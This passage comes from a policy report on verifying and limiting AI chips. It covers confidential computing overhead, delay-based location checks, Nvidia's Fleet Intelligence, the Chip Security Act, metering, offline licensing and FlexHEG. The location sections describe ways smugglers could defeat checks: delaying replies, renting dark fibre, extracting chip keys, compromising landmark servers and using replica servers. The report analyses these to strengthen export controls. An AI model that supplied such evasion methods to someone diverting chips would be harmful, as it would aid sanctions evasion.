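Other tests show a much wider range. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) measured ordinary queries to language models. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tested an H100 on Google Cloud by sending requests to two models at a steady rate. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested an H100 while repeatedly swapping models in and out of its memory, encrypting and decrypting the weights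 each time. Asad and Grunseid tested a server with eight Blackwell B200 chips.

The table converts their results to the share of normal output that a user loses.

| Work | Chips | Output lost | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical queries | Hopper | Under 7% for most | Zhu and colleagues |
| Steady requests to two models | One H100 | 15% and 17% | Wang and colleagues |
| Repeated swapping of models | One H100 | 31–41% | Martínez Ibarra and colleagues |
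| Queries, standard software | One B200 | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Queries, tuned software | One B200 | Under 1% in most tests | Asad and Grunseid |
| Long answers, tuned software | Four or eight B200s | 1.5–3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training | Eight B200s | 10–19% | Asad and Grunseid |

Wang and colleagues report the losses as 17.7 and 21.1 percent, but they divide by the slower speed, which makes the losses look larger.

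Most of the difference between the results for a single B200 comes from software. The CPU sends the AI chip a stream of instructions, and each one took about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. In one test, each step added one token, or piece of a word, to each of eight answers and took about 185 instructions. The delays added about 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5. Standard software could also leave the chip idle after each step while the CPU collected the new tokens. Asad and Grunseid removed nearly all of the slowdown by bundling the instructions and collecting the tokens in the background.

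Encryption between chips is harder to avoid. It slowed the links by roughly 10 to 18 percent, which hurts training most because the chips exchange data constantly. The 19 percent loss came from a run in a low-precision number format, and Asad and Grunseid exclude that run from their headline figure for training.

Their results are encouraging, but they work for a confidential computing company, and Nvidia would benefit from a low figure. Wang and colleagues at Mozilla suggest reserving 15 to 25 percent extra capacity on similar H100 systems, which seems a safer guide for a customer who hasn't tuned the software.

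None of these tests shows how much confidential computing would slow the largest training runs, which spread across many servers. Confidential mode on the B200 system blocked direct transfers between a network card and an AI chip's memory, so data going to another server had to take a slower route through the CPU. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the effect. Without that measurement, no one can say whether developers would accept a scheme that used confidential computing to verify a frontier training run.

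### AMD, Intel and Google

Nvidia's system already involves AMD and Intel, whose CPUs create the confidential virtual machine. Intel also runs an attestation service called Trust Authority. According to Intel, Trust Authority checks the CPU's evidence itself but passes an Nvidia chip's evidence to Nvidia's own service, and it cannot issue a combined result if Nvidia's service is down.

Less information is available about AMD's AI chips. CNAS named AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia among the firms whose chips have many of the features that governance would need, but its list covers ordinary processors as well as AI chips. VentureBeat describes AMD's Helios rack as an open-standards alternative to Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack, which encrypts every internal connection. Open standards would make Helios easier for outsiders to study, but they don't guarantee that Helios encrypts the same connections.

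Google Cloud rents out Nvidia H100s in confidential virtual machines, which let customers attest the chips. Google also runs its own remote checks on the chips in its data centres, but outsiders learn nothing from these unless Google shares the evidence or a way to collect it.

### Common ground with AI laboratories

An AI laboratory that rents chips has to put its most valuable files, the model weights, on another company's machines. Attestation lets the laboratory keep the model encrypted until the server's state has been verified. *NVIDIA Releases Zero-Trust AI Factory Reference Architecture* (2026) describes an Nvidia design that releases a model's decryption key only after attestation, so the company running the server never sees the weights. Nvidia is also offering a product called Confidential Bare Metal to "frontier model builders" who want to run their models on other companies'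 infrastructure.

This makes it much easier for researchers to start working with a chip company than if they asked for a new governance feature. CNAS pointed out in December 2024 that leading AI developers wanted better confidential computing, and that research to protect their models would also help governance mechanisms because the threats are mostly the same. A researcher who finds a way for attestation to cover more of a server has something to offer Nvidia's customers. The overlap ends when the chip's owner is trying to cheat, because a government hiding a training run can leave confidential mode off.

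### What researchers can do without the maker

A researcher can rent a confidential H100 from a cloud provider today and check its attestation. Nvidia has released verification software, some of it open source. Nvidia's reference values, which cover network equipment as well as AI chips, are available through a public interface documented on a wiki page of the IETF, an internet standards body.

Researchers can also build on attestation. They could write a program that trains a model and records how much computing it used, then run it in a confidential virtual machine. Others could examine the program and use the CPU's signed report to confirm that the same program was started. An inspector with access to a data centre could also record each chip's public key and use it to recognise the chip on a later visit. Neither project would need new firmware, but both would need the owner's cooperation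 and would miss any chips the owner hid.

Independent security research is also possible, though it takes more equipment. Gu and colleagues controlled a whole server, including the operator's side, which a cloud customer cannot control. They modified the open-source parts of Nvidia's driver and recorded 4,394 memory transfers between the driver and the chip. They reported their security findings to Nvidia before publishing.

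Even this work depends on Nvidia in a small way, because a verifier running on a researcher's own machine still uses Nvidia's services to check whether a certificate is valid and to download reference values. If Nvidia withdrew these services, outsiders would have to rely on old copies and could no longer tell whether a chip's certificate had been revoked.

### What needs the maker

**Signed firmware.** An H100 runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed. A researcher cannot make the chip refuse to work outside confidential mode, or count its own computations and include the total in its report, because either change would probably require new firmware. The researcher could still write the code and test the idea in a simulation without Nvidia's signature.

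**Keys and certificates.** Only Nvidia can certify that a key belongs to one of its chips. Nvidia would also have to agree to any new key store, or to a further secret key controlled by a government.

Gu and colleagues could not establish which of two security processors on the H100 produces the attestation report, because a talk by Nvidia engineers pointed to one and the company's patents to the other. They also could not assess how well the main route programs use to send work to the chip is protected, because the software that handles it is closed-source. A full security review would need the firmware's source code and the register specifications, probably under a confidentiality agreement.

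Nvidia first tried to add confidential computing to Ampere, the generation before Hopper, using new firmware and existing circuits that it had designed to protect films from copying. This could keep data secret but could not hide a program's code or prevent tampering, and Nvidia offered it only as a private trial with Microsoft. Full protection required new hardware, which Nvidia added to the H100, a Hopper chip, after its engineers requested it late in the chip's development.

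## Checking where a chip is

Attestation can prove what a chip is, but not where it is. In delay-based location verification, a server at a known place, which researchers call a landmark, measures how long the chip takes to return its signed reply.

Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond, so the time limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance (km) = 200 × round-trip time (ms) ÷ 2

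If the signed reply arrives within 5 milliseconds, the signal took 2.5 milliseconds each way on average, and the chip is at most 500 kilometres from the server. It may be much closer, because internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues, and every millisecond the chip spends signing its reply adds 100 kilometres to the limit.

The first detailed study of this method for AI chips was *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) published in 2024. It also considered simpler methods, such as GPS and internet addresses. Researchers have faked GPS signals with equipment costing about $200, and satellite signals may not reach a rack inside a data centre. Internet addresses are also easy to disguise. A short delay is harder to fake because no signal can travel faster than light.

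### From one server to several

One reply shows that the chip is somewhere inside a circle around the server. With several servers, the chip has to be where all the circles overlap.

Suppose server A is 800 kilometres west of server B. A gets a reply from the chip in 5 milliseconds and B gets one in 4, so the chip is within 500 kilometres of A and 400 kilometres of B. The two circles overlap in a lens 100 kilometres across at its widest point and about 410 kilometres from north to south. A third server, 400 kilometres north of the middle of the lens, gets a reply in 3 milliseconds. The chip must therefore be within 300 kilometres of that server, which leaves only the northern tip of the lens, roughly 100 kilometres long.

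Export enforcement needs less precision because it only has to rule out the restricted countries. IAPS worked through two cases using a server in Osaka and real network delays. In one, a signal from a data centre in Tokyo took 4.665 milliseconds one way, which put the chip within 933 kilometres of Osaka and therefore outside China. Part of North Korea was also within that distance, but IAPS thought such a fast connection from there was extremely unlikely.

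In the other case, a smuggler had moved the chip to Shanghai. The signal took 24.24 milliseconds, so the chip could be at most 4,848 kilometres away. A circle of that radius includes Japan and much of China, so the result doesn't show that the chip is in Shanghai. But the owner has failed to prove that it is outside China, which would give a regulator a reason to investigate.

A bad connection can make an honest owner look suspicious. According to IAPS, a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai takes about 356 milliseconds on average, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is about nine times as far away. With a reply that slow, the distance limit is 35,600 kilometres, so the chip could be anywhere on Earth.

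The remedy is to put servers close to the chips, especially near restricted countries. IAPS thought a few servers would be enough for regions far from those countries, such as North America, while parts of East Asia and Eastern Europe might need one for each major city. It estimated the whole world would need several dozen at most.

### Slowing a reply down or speeding it up

A chip's owner can delay a reply or send it by a longer route. This widens the circle of possible locations, which still contains the chip's true position. A delay can therefore stop a chip in Tokyo from proving that it is outside China, but it can't help a chip in Shanghai do so. IAPS therefore suggests that the regulator treat a location as unverified if the reply takes longer than a set time.

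Delaying replies can help a cheat if the regulator checks only whether a chip could be in a given place, not whether it must be there. The Russian exclave of Kaliningrad is about 100 kilometres from Gdańsk in Poland, so a chip in Kaliningrad will pass a check of whether it could be in Gdańsk. A slower reply widens the area where the chip could be. To rule out Kaliningrad, a server in Gdańsk would need a reply in less than a millisecond.

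Some location systems use many delays to calculate the chip's most likely position, rather than only its maximum distance. An owner who slows the replies to some servers more than others can shift that estimate. In earlier research that IAPS cites, attackers who added delays moved a target's apparent position by up to 1,000 kilometres, with a 74 percent chance of avoiding detection.

Speeding up a reply would be more useful to a smuggler. One way is to rent dark fibre, unused optical cable that avoids the detours and congestion of the public internet. IAPS estimated that a line from Kaliningrad to Gdańsk would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. A private line could fool a regulator who has allowed for ordinary internet delays, but not one who calculates distance using the speed of light in fibre. Shanghai is roughly 1,360 kilometres from Osaka, so even a straight cable would need 6.8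 milliseconds each way, and a circle drawn around Osaka from that delay would still reach Shanghai.

Radio or laser links could in principle be faster, because light travels through air at nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond. A straight chain of them could carry the signal from Shanghai to Osaka in about 4.5 milliseconds, slightly faster than the ordinary connection from Tokyo. IAPS doubted that this would be practical, since converting the signal at each end takes time.

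A regulator could close the gap by using 300 kilometres per millisecond in the calculation. But the Tokyo chip's reply time would allow a distance of about 1,400 kilometres, far enough to reach China, so an honest owner would fail the check. After some experiments with real delays, IAPS thought this stricter calculation might wrongly fail more than half of the chips it checked. A server in Tokyo would solve the problem for that chip, but this approach requires a denser network of servers.

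### When another machine answers

These calculations locate whatever machine signed the reply. If a smuggler extracts a chip's secret key, an ordinary computer near the server can send a reply on time with a valid signature while the real chip runs in China.

Extracting a key from an Nvidia chip would be difficult, but *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) says focused ion beams and laser scanning microscopes might do it. Each chip has its own key, so a smuggler with thousands of chips would have to extract thousands of keys or find a flaw that exposes many at once. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports mandatory checks, concedes that software and firmware versions are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware. It argues that they would still deter large projects, which would have to fake the locations of thousands of chips.

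Tee and Happel propose identifying the chip by its physical quirks instead of a stored key. Their program makes many parts of the chip race to read and increase a shared counter. Small manufacturing differences affect the order in which they reach it, and that order serves as a fingerprint. A new random number changes the race for each check, so replaying an old answer doesn't work. In tests on 24 Nvidia H200s, the program matched a single new fingerprint to the right chip 98.8 percent of the time. When it took the better match from two runs, it made no mistakes.

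Twenty-four chips is a very small sample, and the fingerprints might change with temperature or age. Timing could be a bigger difficulty. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, so if the expected running time is wrong by 1 percent, the error is 29 milliseconds, which corresponds to 2,900 kilometres. A smuggler who could run the program slightly faster could use the time saved to hide a move to another country. Tee and Happel recognise this risk but have not tested how well the method resists it. They also say that proprietary knowledge of how the chips work would greatly help with security testing, and that someone would have to record the fingerprints before the chips went on sale. Both would be much easier with Nvidia's help.

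A smuggler might also take over a landmark server and make it report false times. In another study cited by IAPS, attackers who controlled a third of the servers moved the apparent location by about 700 kilometres. A chip that is switched off in a warehouse or in transit cannot reply. A regulator can treat a missing reply as a warning sign only if it knows which chips should be replying, so IAPS wanted a central register of chips and their declared locations.

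### What it would cost and how well it has worked

IAPS estimated that a software-based system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. It very tentatively estimated that each server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. At the top of those ranges, 36 servers would cost about $810,000 over three years.

A later IAPS report, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), gives much higher running costs. It puts firmware development at under $1 million and the servers at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. It attributes both figures to the 2024 study, but the range for the servers does not appear there, so the assumptions behind it are unclear. At $6,500 per server, $2.5 million would pay for more than 380 servers. Either estimate is small compared with the price of a single large cluster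 of chips, so cost is probably not what has held the idea back.

Evidence that the method works on AI chips is thinner. Avellar and Grunewald say that the H100 prototype, which they call "rudimentary", succeeded, but they give no figure for its accuracy. IAPS cites research that located ordinary internet-connected devices with a median error of under 10 kilometres, but only with excellent server coverage. Neither result shows how often the method would fail to confirm that a chip in, say, Vietnam was outside China.

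O'Gara and colleagues list this among the open questions. They also ask whether a system could handle millions of chips, how to protect the servers from attackers who flood them with traffic, and what to do about data centres that stay off the internet for security. Researchers could begin to measure false alarms without Nvidia. They could rent chips that support attestation at known sites and use servers in several countries to time the chips' replies.

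### Compared with sending an inspector

Avellar and Grunewald compared delay-based checks with other ways to find out whether a chip is where it should be. They considered only methods that could be in use within about a year. The ratings in the table are their own judgements, not test results.

| Method | Effectiveness | Intrusion | How someone could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Low | Low | Forge papers or hide behind complicated ownership |
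| On-site inspection | High | High | Fill the racks with replicas |
| Fixed video cameras | Medium | Moderate, during installation | Substitute AI-generated video |
| Video tour directed by an auditor | Medium | Moderate | Substitute AI-generated video |
| Demanding the return of random chips | High | Moderate | Put the requested serial number on another chip |
| Delay-based checks | High | Low | Extract keys, use faster connections or take over a server |

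A 2026 criminal case shows why visits alone are not enough. US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server manufacturer Supermicro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme used non-working replica servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers in place of equipment that was already gone. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that the equipment runs, and suggest attestation as a stronger way to confirm a chip's identity. A replica would fail attestation because it has no valid key.

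An unusual alternative is random returns, in which BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owners perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. Data centres already replace some chips because of faults. In a study of 1,056 Nvidia processors at an American supercomputing centre, staff physically replaced about 0.45 percent a year, so a small number of requests would not add much work. The embassy would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a fake chip.

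The "high" rating for delay-based checks looks generous when the only known prototype is rudimentary. Still, these checks cover periods that the other methods mostly miss, because a server can contact its chips every hour while an inspector sees a data centre for only a day. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using delays for continuous monitoring and sending inspectors to high-risk sites or where a result looks wrong. BIS has too few people to visit every site, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even the $450 million requested for it for 2027 would fix the shortage.

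### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025, Nvidia introduced optional monitoring software that let customers watch for overheating, power surges and mismatched software, and see where each chip was running. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, noted that the software could not disable a chip, and judged it unlikely to do much against smuggling because operators could choose not to use it.

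The software's open-source agent, a program on the customer's server, sends data about the chips to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The software combines this data with network delays to estimate each chip's location, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the agent can read data from the chips but not change anything on them, and that it works with Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, with attestation added for the latter two. Hopper chips also support attestation, but TecnoAndroid does not list it among the tool's functions for them, so Hopper entries in Fleet Intelligence may be easier to fake.

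Participation became less voluntary in November 2026. Early that month, Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, who get preferred access to its chips. Nvidia had not said whether existing partners would have to enrol too. It did not automatically receive location data from every customer using the software.

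On 30 November Nvidia extended the requirement to some neoclouds outside the United States. The announcement came amid a scandal over Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore suspected of diverting chips to China. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported that Nvidia would also check customers' sites after delivery.

Nvidia counts more than 100,000 processors as covered but has not published a breakdown by country, which would show how many are in places where smugglers operate. Most could belong to customers who were never likely to divert them. The announcement also left out when the requirement takes effect and how location checks will work during audits, according to TecnoAndroid. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for refusing.

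Outsiders can inspect the agent's code to see what data it collects, but not how Nvidia's cloud service turns that data into a location or how often it gets the location wrong. The agent also runs on a machine that the customer controls, so a dishonest customer might try to alter its reports. Attestation makes it harder to report a chip that doesn't exist, but it doesn't prove that the rest of the server's data is true.

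A joint test could answer much of this. Nvidia could let researchers place chips at sites unknown to the company, try to disguise their locations, and publish how many the service found. The test would require no change to the chip and little confidential information.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of location checking for exported AI chips, but not necessarily delay-based checking. In June 2026, Bill Huizenga, a Republican representative and one of the act's sponsors, offered a text for the House defence bill that was more flexible than the 2025 version (Huizenga 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*).

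His text calls for a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. The permitted methods include:

- regular on-site audits or inventories;
- regular statements that every chip is accounted for, from a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another organisation that the Commerce Department trusts;
- location checks that time a chip's replies to a trusted server.

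A US company that makes such statements must certify that it keeps secure and continuous control over the chips. An American cloud provider with its own data centres abroad could probably comply this way without timing any signals. The department could set different requirements for different regions and companies, so it might reserve delay-based checks for places with more smuggling.

The deadlines in Huizenga's text run from the day the act becomes law:

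| Time after enactment | What the Commerce Department must do |
|---|---|
| 210 days | Report to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose |
| 270 days | Publish proposed regulations |
| One year | Issue the final rule and require the mechanisms on exported chips |
| Two years, then annually for three years | Assess whether the mechanisms need strengthening |

The department could require stronger mechanisms up to two years after completing an assessment. It could also keep a record of where each exported chip is and who is using it.

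Huizenga's text does not direct the department to require a kill switch or to make companies change a chip's hardware for location verification. It does not cover chips inside the United States or foundries that do not design the chips they make. The department could waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on US competitiveness and other conditions were met, but it would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis.

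The act would cost the government little. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031. It also estimates that companies that don't need export licences would spend less than $214 million a year, the threshold in federal law for a costly mandate, to meet the act's demands for information. This second estimate excludes what Nvidia would spend on the mechanisms, because the conditions of an export licence do not legally count as mandates.

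By November 2026 the act's future depended on the annual defence bill. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Senate's version already included the act and two other chip measures. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach all three to the final package, according to Eastland. People familiar with the talks told her the bills had changed very little.

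As of 4 December, negotiators had not released the final text, and Congress still had to pass the package. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the act had a good chance of becoming law. Huizenga's June text is a useful guide to what the act might require, but the final details could differ.

### The argument over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the proposed tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia told him something different in private.

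Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had worked with him on the technical questions. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", but said they never put it in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) relays the interview and reports that Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm his account.

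Foster wants the bill to pass, and nobody else has confirmed the conversation. But Nvidia's actions support part of what he says. It makes customers use a location tool for government audits, so it can hardly regard every form of tracking as impossible. The association's word "untested" is better supported, because neither Nvidia nor the researchers who built the H100 prototype have published error rates. A tool that can monitor a cooperative customer may still fail against a smuggler.

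The bill has also become easier to comply with. Because companies can comply through audits and inventories, it is hard to argue that compliance is technically infeasible. The remaining dispute is over which method regulators will require, and for which customers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy separately objects that adding location checks to chips could create new security weaknesses.

### Customers who never touch the chip

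Location checks cannot show who is using a chip. A data centre in Malaysia could keep every chip in its authorised rack, pass every inspection and still rent the computing power to a developer in China. Some Chinese companies already rent Nvidia chips abroad this way, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

The Commerce Department rule that changed the licence requirements for foundries, which took effect on 19 November 2026, also addresses part of this problem. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) explains that exporters now need a licence for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and some other countries. A data centre operator that already has covered chips may also need a licence if it starts using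 them to supply significant computing power to a company headquartered in China.

The rule regulates the shipment and use of the hardware. Another bill, the Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would let the department require licenses for remote access itself when that access could pose a serious risk to US national security or foreign policy. Nvidia says it is implementing the November rule worldwide and supports legislation to give the rule explicit legal authority.

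Enforcing the rule requires evidence that a location check doesn't provide. The data centre's operator has to know who its customers are and who owns them, because a Chinese company could rent through a front company, just as smugglers buy through one. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that auditors examine how much computing capacity cloud companies provide to each customer, a method they rate as new and moderately effective. An auditor could compare those records with the number of chips on the site, which a location check would help to confirm.

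## Checking and limiting what a chip computes

If two governments agree to limit the size of the models they train, an inspector has to know something about a chip's calculations to detect whether it is helping to train a larger one. The chip's location and the identity of its renter don't show this. To prevent such training, a regulator also needs a way to limit what the chip computes.

Researchers who study international agreements have done much of the work on such checks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could verify rules on projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers how the United States and China could each confirm that the other was keeping a deal. In July 2026 employees of AI companies added their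 support in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", but it does not commit their employers or the companies that supply the chips to anything.

The proposals differ greatly in what they require of a chip designer. Limiting the data that leaves a server can be done without changing the chip. Licensing and counting calculations both need at least new firmware, and FlexHEG adds a second processor and a protective enclosure.

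### Limiting the data that leaves a server

A large model's weights take up far more space than the text it produces, so a server that only answers questions can use a slow connection to the outside world. A slow connection delays anyone trying to steal the weights.

If the weights fill one terabyte, a thief who had broken into the server could copy them in about 17 minutes at one gigabyte per second. At 100 kilobytes per second, the theft would take nearly four months, but the server could still send out about 25,000 tokens of text per second, assuming four bytes each.

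A network card, a switch or a separate box on the server's only outgoing line can enforce the limit. The device counts the bytes going out, holds back anything above the limit and alerts the owner's security staff. No regulator has to receive a report. The AI chip needs no new firmware or circuits, so a data centre's owner could set this up without asking Nvidia. But the limit has to cover the whole site, because otherwise a thief who controlled 100 servers could take a different piece of the file from each and finish in little more than a day.

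A slow connection could also keep chips out of a large training run. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange gradients, the corrections to the model's weights, and sending these takes far more bandwidth than sending text. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow link to everything else. Inspectors would need physical access to the site but wouldn't need to see the owner's code. Scher and Thiergart think this setup would take only minor changes to existing technology.

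Building a limit into the chip would require more work from the designer, but the limit would stay with the chip after export. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests exporting chips with limited networking to countries that could not buy normal ones. One version, from a BIS request for comments, would limit a chip to less than one gigabyte per second when communicating outside an approved group. Each chip could also encrypt what it sends so that only approved partners can read it, as Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*.

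*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the April 2026 survey of 20 mechanisms, rates limits inside the chip as speculative and limits outside it as achievable in the near term. It also questions how long either would remain useful against large training runs. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, and in one such project the machines synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Nobody has published an analysis of how low a limit would have to be to stop the largest runs without also stopping legitimate scientific computing. The case for using limits to slow theft is stronger, because a thief has to move the whole file, although compression could make it smaller.

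### Counting calculations

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Regulators have no independent technical way to check the figures developers report. Metering would let them compare those figures with counts from the chips.

An H100 already has counters for its arithmetic operations, memory accesses and traffic over its links. A basic meter built on them could work like this:

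1. When the chip starts, it reads its last total from protected memory.
2. The total rises as the chip works.
3. At set intervals, the chip's root of trust signs the total together with the chip's identity.
4. The owner sends the signed total to a regulator or treaty inspectorate, which compares it with the work the owner has declared.

Nvidia would have to write and sign the new firmware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls this the cheapest and weakest kind of meter, because Nvidia designed the counters for debugging and firmware can alter them. A counter that firmware could not alter would need new circuits. Since confidential mode turns the counters off, Nvidia would also have to find a way to release the total without the detail.

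Even a perfect counter on every chip would not reveal a large training run. Suppose two governments ban runs above 10²⁶ operations, and a developer has 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second:

10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁸) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 289 days

At the end of the run, each chip's counter shows 10²², one ten-thousandth of the limit. A single chip would need about 7,900 years to reach 10²⁶, so a per-chip limit at that level would never stop anything. Lowering the limit to 10²² would stop every busy chip after 289 days, whether it had been used for one very large model or thousands of small ones.

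Adding the counters together doesn't solve the problem either, because a total of 10²⁶ operations is enough for one banned model or for a hundred permitted models of 10²⁴ each. A developer could also describe one long run as a series of unrelated shorter ones. A RAND analysis cited in the survey found that the training of BLOOM, an open language model, could in theory pass as 58 separate jobs of 10²² operations. To tell these cases apart, a regulator needs to know which chips' results went into which model.

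### Offline licensing

A meter only reports what a chip has done. Offline licensing, a form of the operating licence that CNAS described, also limits what it can do next. The arrangement needs a public key stored in the chip, a counter or clock, and a circuit or piece of firmware that can slow the chip down. A typical exchange would go as follows:

1. The chip generates a random number, which the owner sends to the licensor, perhaps a regulator or the manufacturer.
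2. The licensor signs a licence that contains this number and a usage allowance. The number prevents the owner from using an old licence again.
3. The chip checks the signature with its stored public key and adds the allowance.
4. The allowance falls as the chip works. If it reaches zero before a new licence arrives, the chip slows down or stops.

The owner can deliver the licence by any route, so the chip never has to connect to the internet. An expiring licence is also more reliable than a command to stop, because the owner controls what reaches the chip and could block the command. But the licensor can stop a customer's chips by not renewing the licence, which is one reason critics call the idea a kill switch.

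An allowance of 10²¹ operations would last each chip in the earlier example about 29 days. The 289-day run would use ten licences per chip, or 100,000 in all. The licensor would know that 10,000 chips were busy but not whether they were training one model. Before renewing the licences, it could ask for evidence of what the chips had been doing. Petrie and Aarne suggest combining licences with software that records the work for auditors.

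Designs differ in what happens when a licence expires. RAND's version would cut a chip to 1 percent of its normal performance. James Petrie's more drastic proposal would spread thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling a piece of circuitry that the chip needs. When a block's allowance runs out, it would halt that circuitry and cause faults that make the chip unusable. An attacker would have to defeat a great many blocks.

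A basic licence might need only a firmware update, but Petrie's blocks must be in the design before tape-out. Each takes about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion on an H100. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls 40,000 a tight budget once each block has to resist attackers who measure its power use or disturb its voltage.

### Two commercial precedents

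Intel already uses a milder form of licensing in its On Demand programme, which makes some processor features available only to customers with a licence. RAND cited the programme as a commercial example similar to its own scheme. Intel's customers pay to enable features, so they have little reason to attack the licensing mechanism.

In 2021, when cryptocurrency miners were buying up gaming cards, Nvidia released versions that detected the calculations used to mine Ethereum and ran them at about half speed, while other work ran normally. Customers who mined had a strong incentive to attack this limit. Nvidia sold these cards in large numbers, so a chip designer can evidently build and ship a limit on one kind of computation when it has a commercial reason.

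The mining limit did not hold. Nvidia mistakenly released a test driver that lifted it on one model, and mining software later recovered part and then all of the lost speed without anyone opening the cards. A government hiding a training run would have far more money and could take its chips apart. Licensing avoids one weakness of the mining limit because the chip doesn't have to recognise forbidden work, but whoever signs the firmware could still undo it with a careless release, as Nvidia did.

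### FlexHEG

FlexHEG is meant to provide the missing link between a chip's own count and the training run that count belongs to. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes adding two parts to an AI chip, a guarantee processor that observes the chip's work and a secure enclosure that protects both the chip and the processor from interference. The report is part of a three-part series for ARIA, a British research funding agency.

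The idea came from David Dalrymple, who co-wrote the report. In his original version, the devices would enforce agreed rules by themselves and send nothing to any authority, and no authority would need to know who owned them. The report concludes that early versions could not work this way, because malicious intent doesn't show up in a calculation and few governments would trust new devices without occasional inspections. Inspectors would need a register of owners and locations. In the current version, the owner can send out limited reports.

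**The guarantee processor** works best on the only path by which data enters and leaves the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne call a part in this position an interlock. A job on many chips would run roughly like this:

1. The owner declares which devices will exchange data.
2. Each guarantee processor looks up its partners' public keys in a local table, or asks an outside authority to approve the connections.
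3. It creates a key for the data its chip will send and shares the key only with approved partners.
4. As the chips work, the processors decrypt incoming data, encrypt outgoing data and record what passes through.
5. At the end, they combine their records and sign a certificate, stating for example that a model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

The owner passes the certificate to a regulator, another government or a customer. The certificate doesn't have to reveal the exact count, the code or the data. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links would take computing power equal to about 3 percent of the chip's own, unless a dedicated circuit did the encryption.

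A guarantee processor could go in several places. Nvidia's chips reportedly contain between 10 and 40 small control processors, and new firmware might allow one of them to serve as the guarantee processor. Nvidia would have to sign that firmware, and outsiders would find it hard to check code running on a proprietary chip. New circuits in the AI chip would have the best access to its computations, but they could only be added to future generations of chips.

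Petrie and Aarne think the network card is the most promising part for outsiders to modify. It already handles the traffic between servers, and Amazon is fitting its own cards in Nvidia's racks, so a swap is practical. But traffic between chips in the same server doesn't pass through the network card. The card might have to read the AI chip's memory directly, which Nvidia's confidential computing blocks, so even the add-on version may need Nvidia to change something.

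The enclosure can surround one chip, a server tray or a whole rack. Its wall might contain a fine electrical mesh, with sensors that detect a break in it. If the device only has to verify past work, an enclosure that shows signs of tampering to an inspector may be enough. If the device has to enforce rules on future work, it should disable the chip before an intruder can remove the guarantee processor. It could do this by blowing tiny fuses, which the designer must build into the chip, or by discharging capacitors, which somebody could add later.

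An AI chip is harder to enclose securely than a bank's security module because of cooling. The chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure wall without giving an attacker a way in. Larger enclosures are easier to build, but they hold more chips that might need repair, and an attacker who breaks into one gets access to every chip inside.

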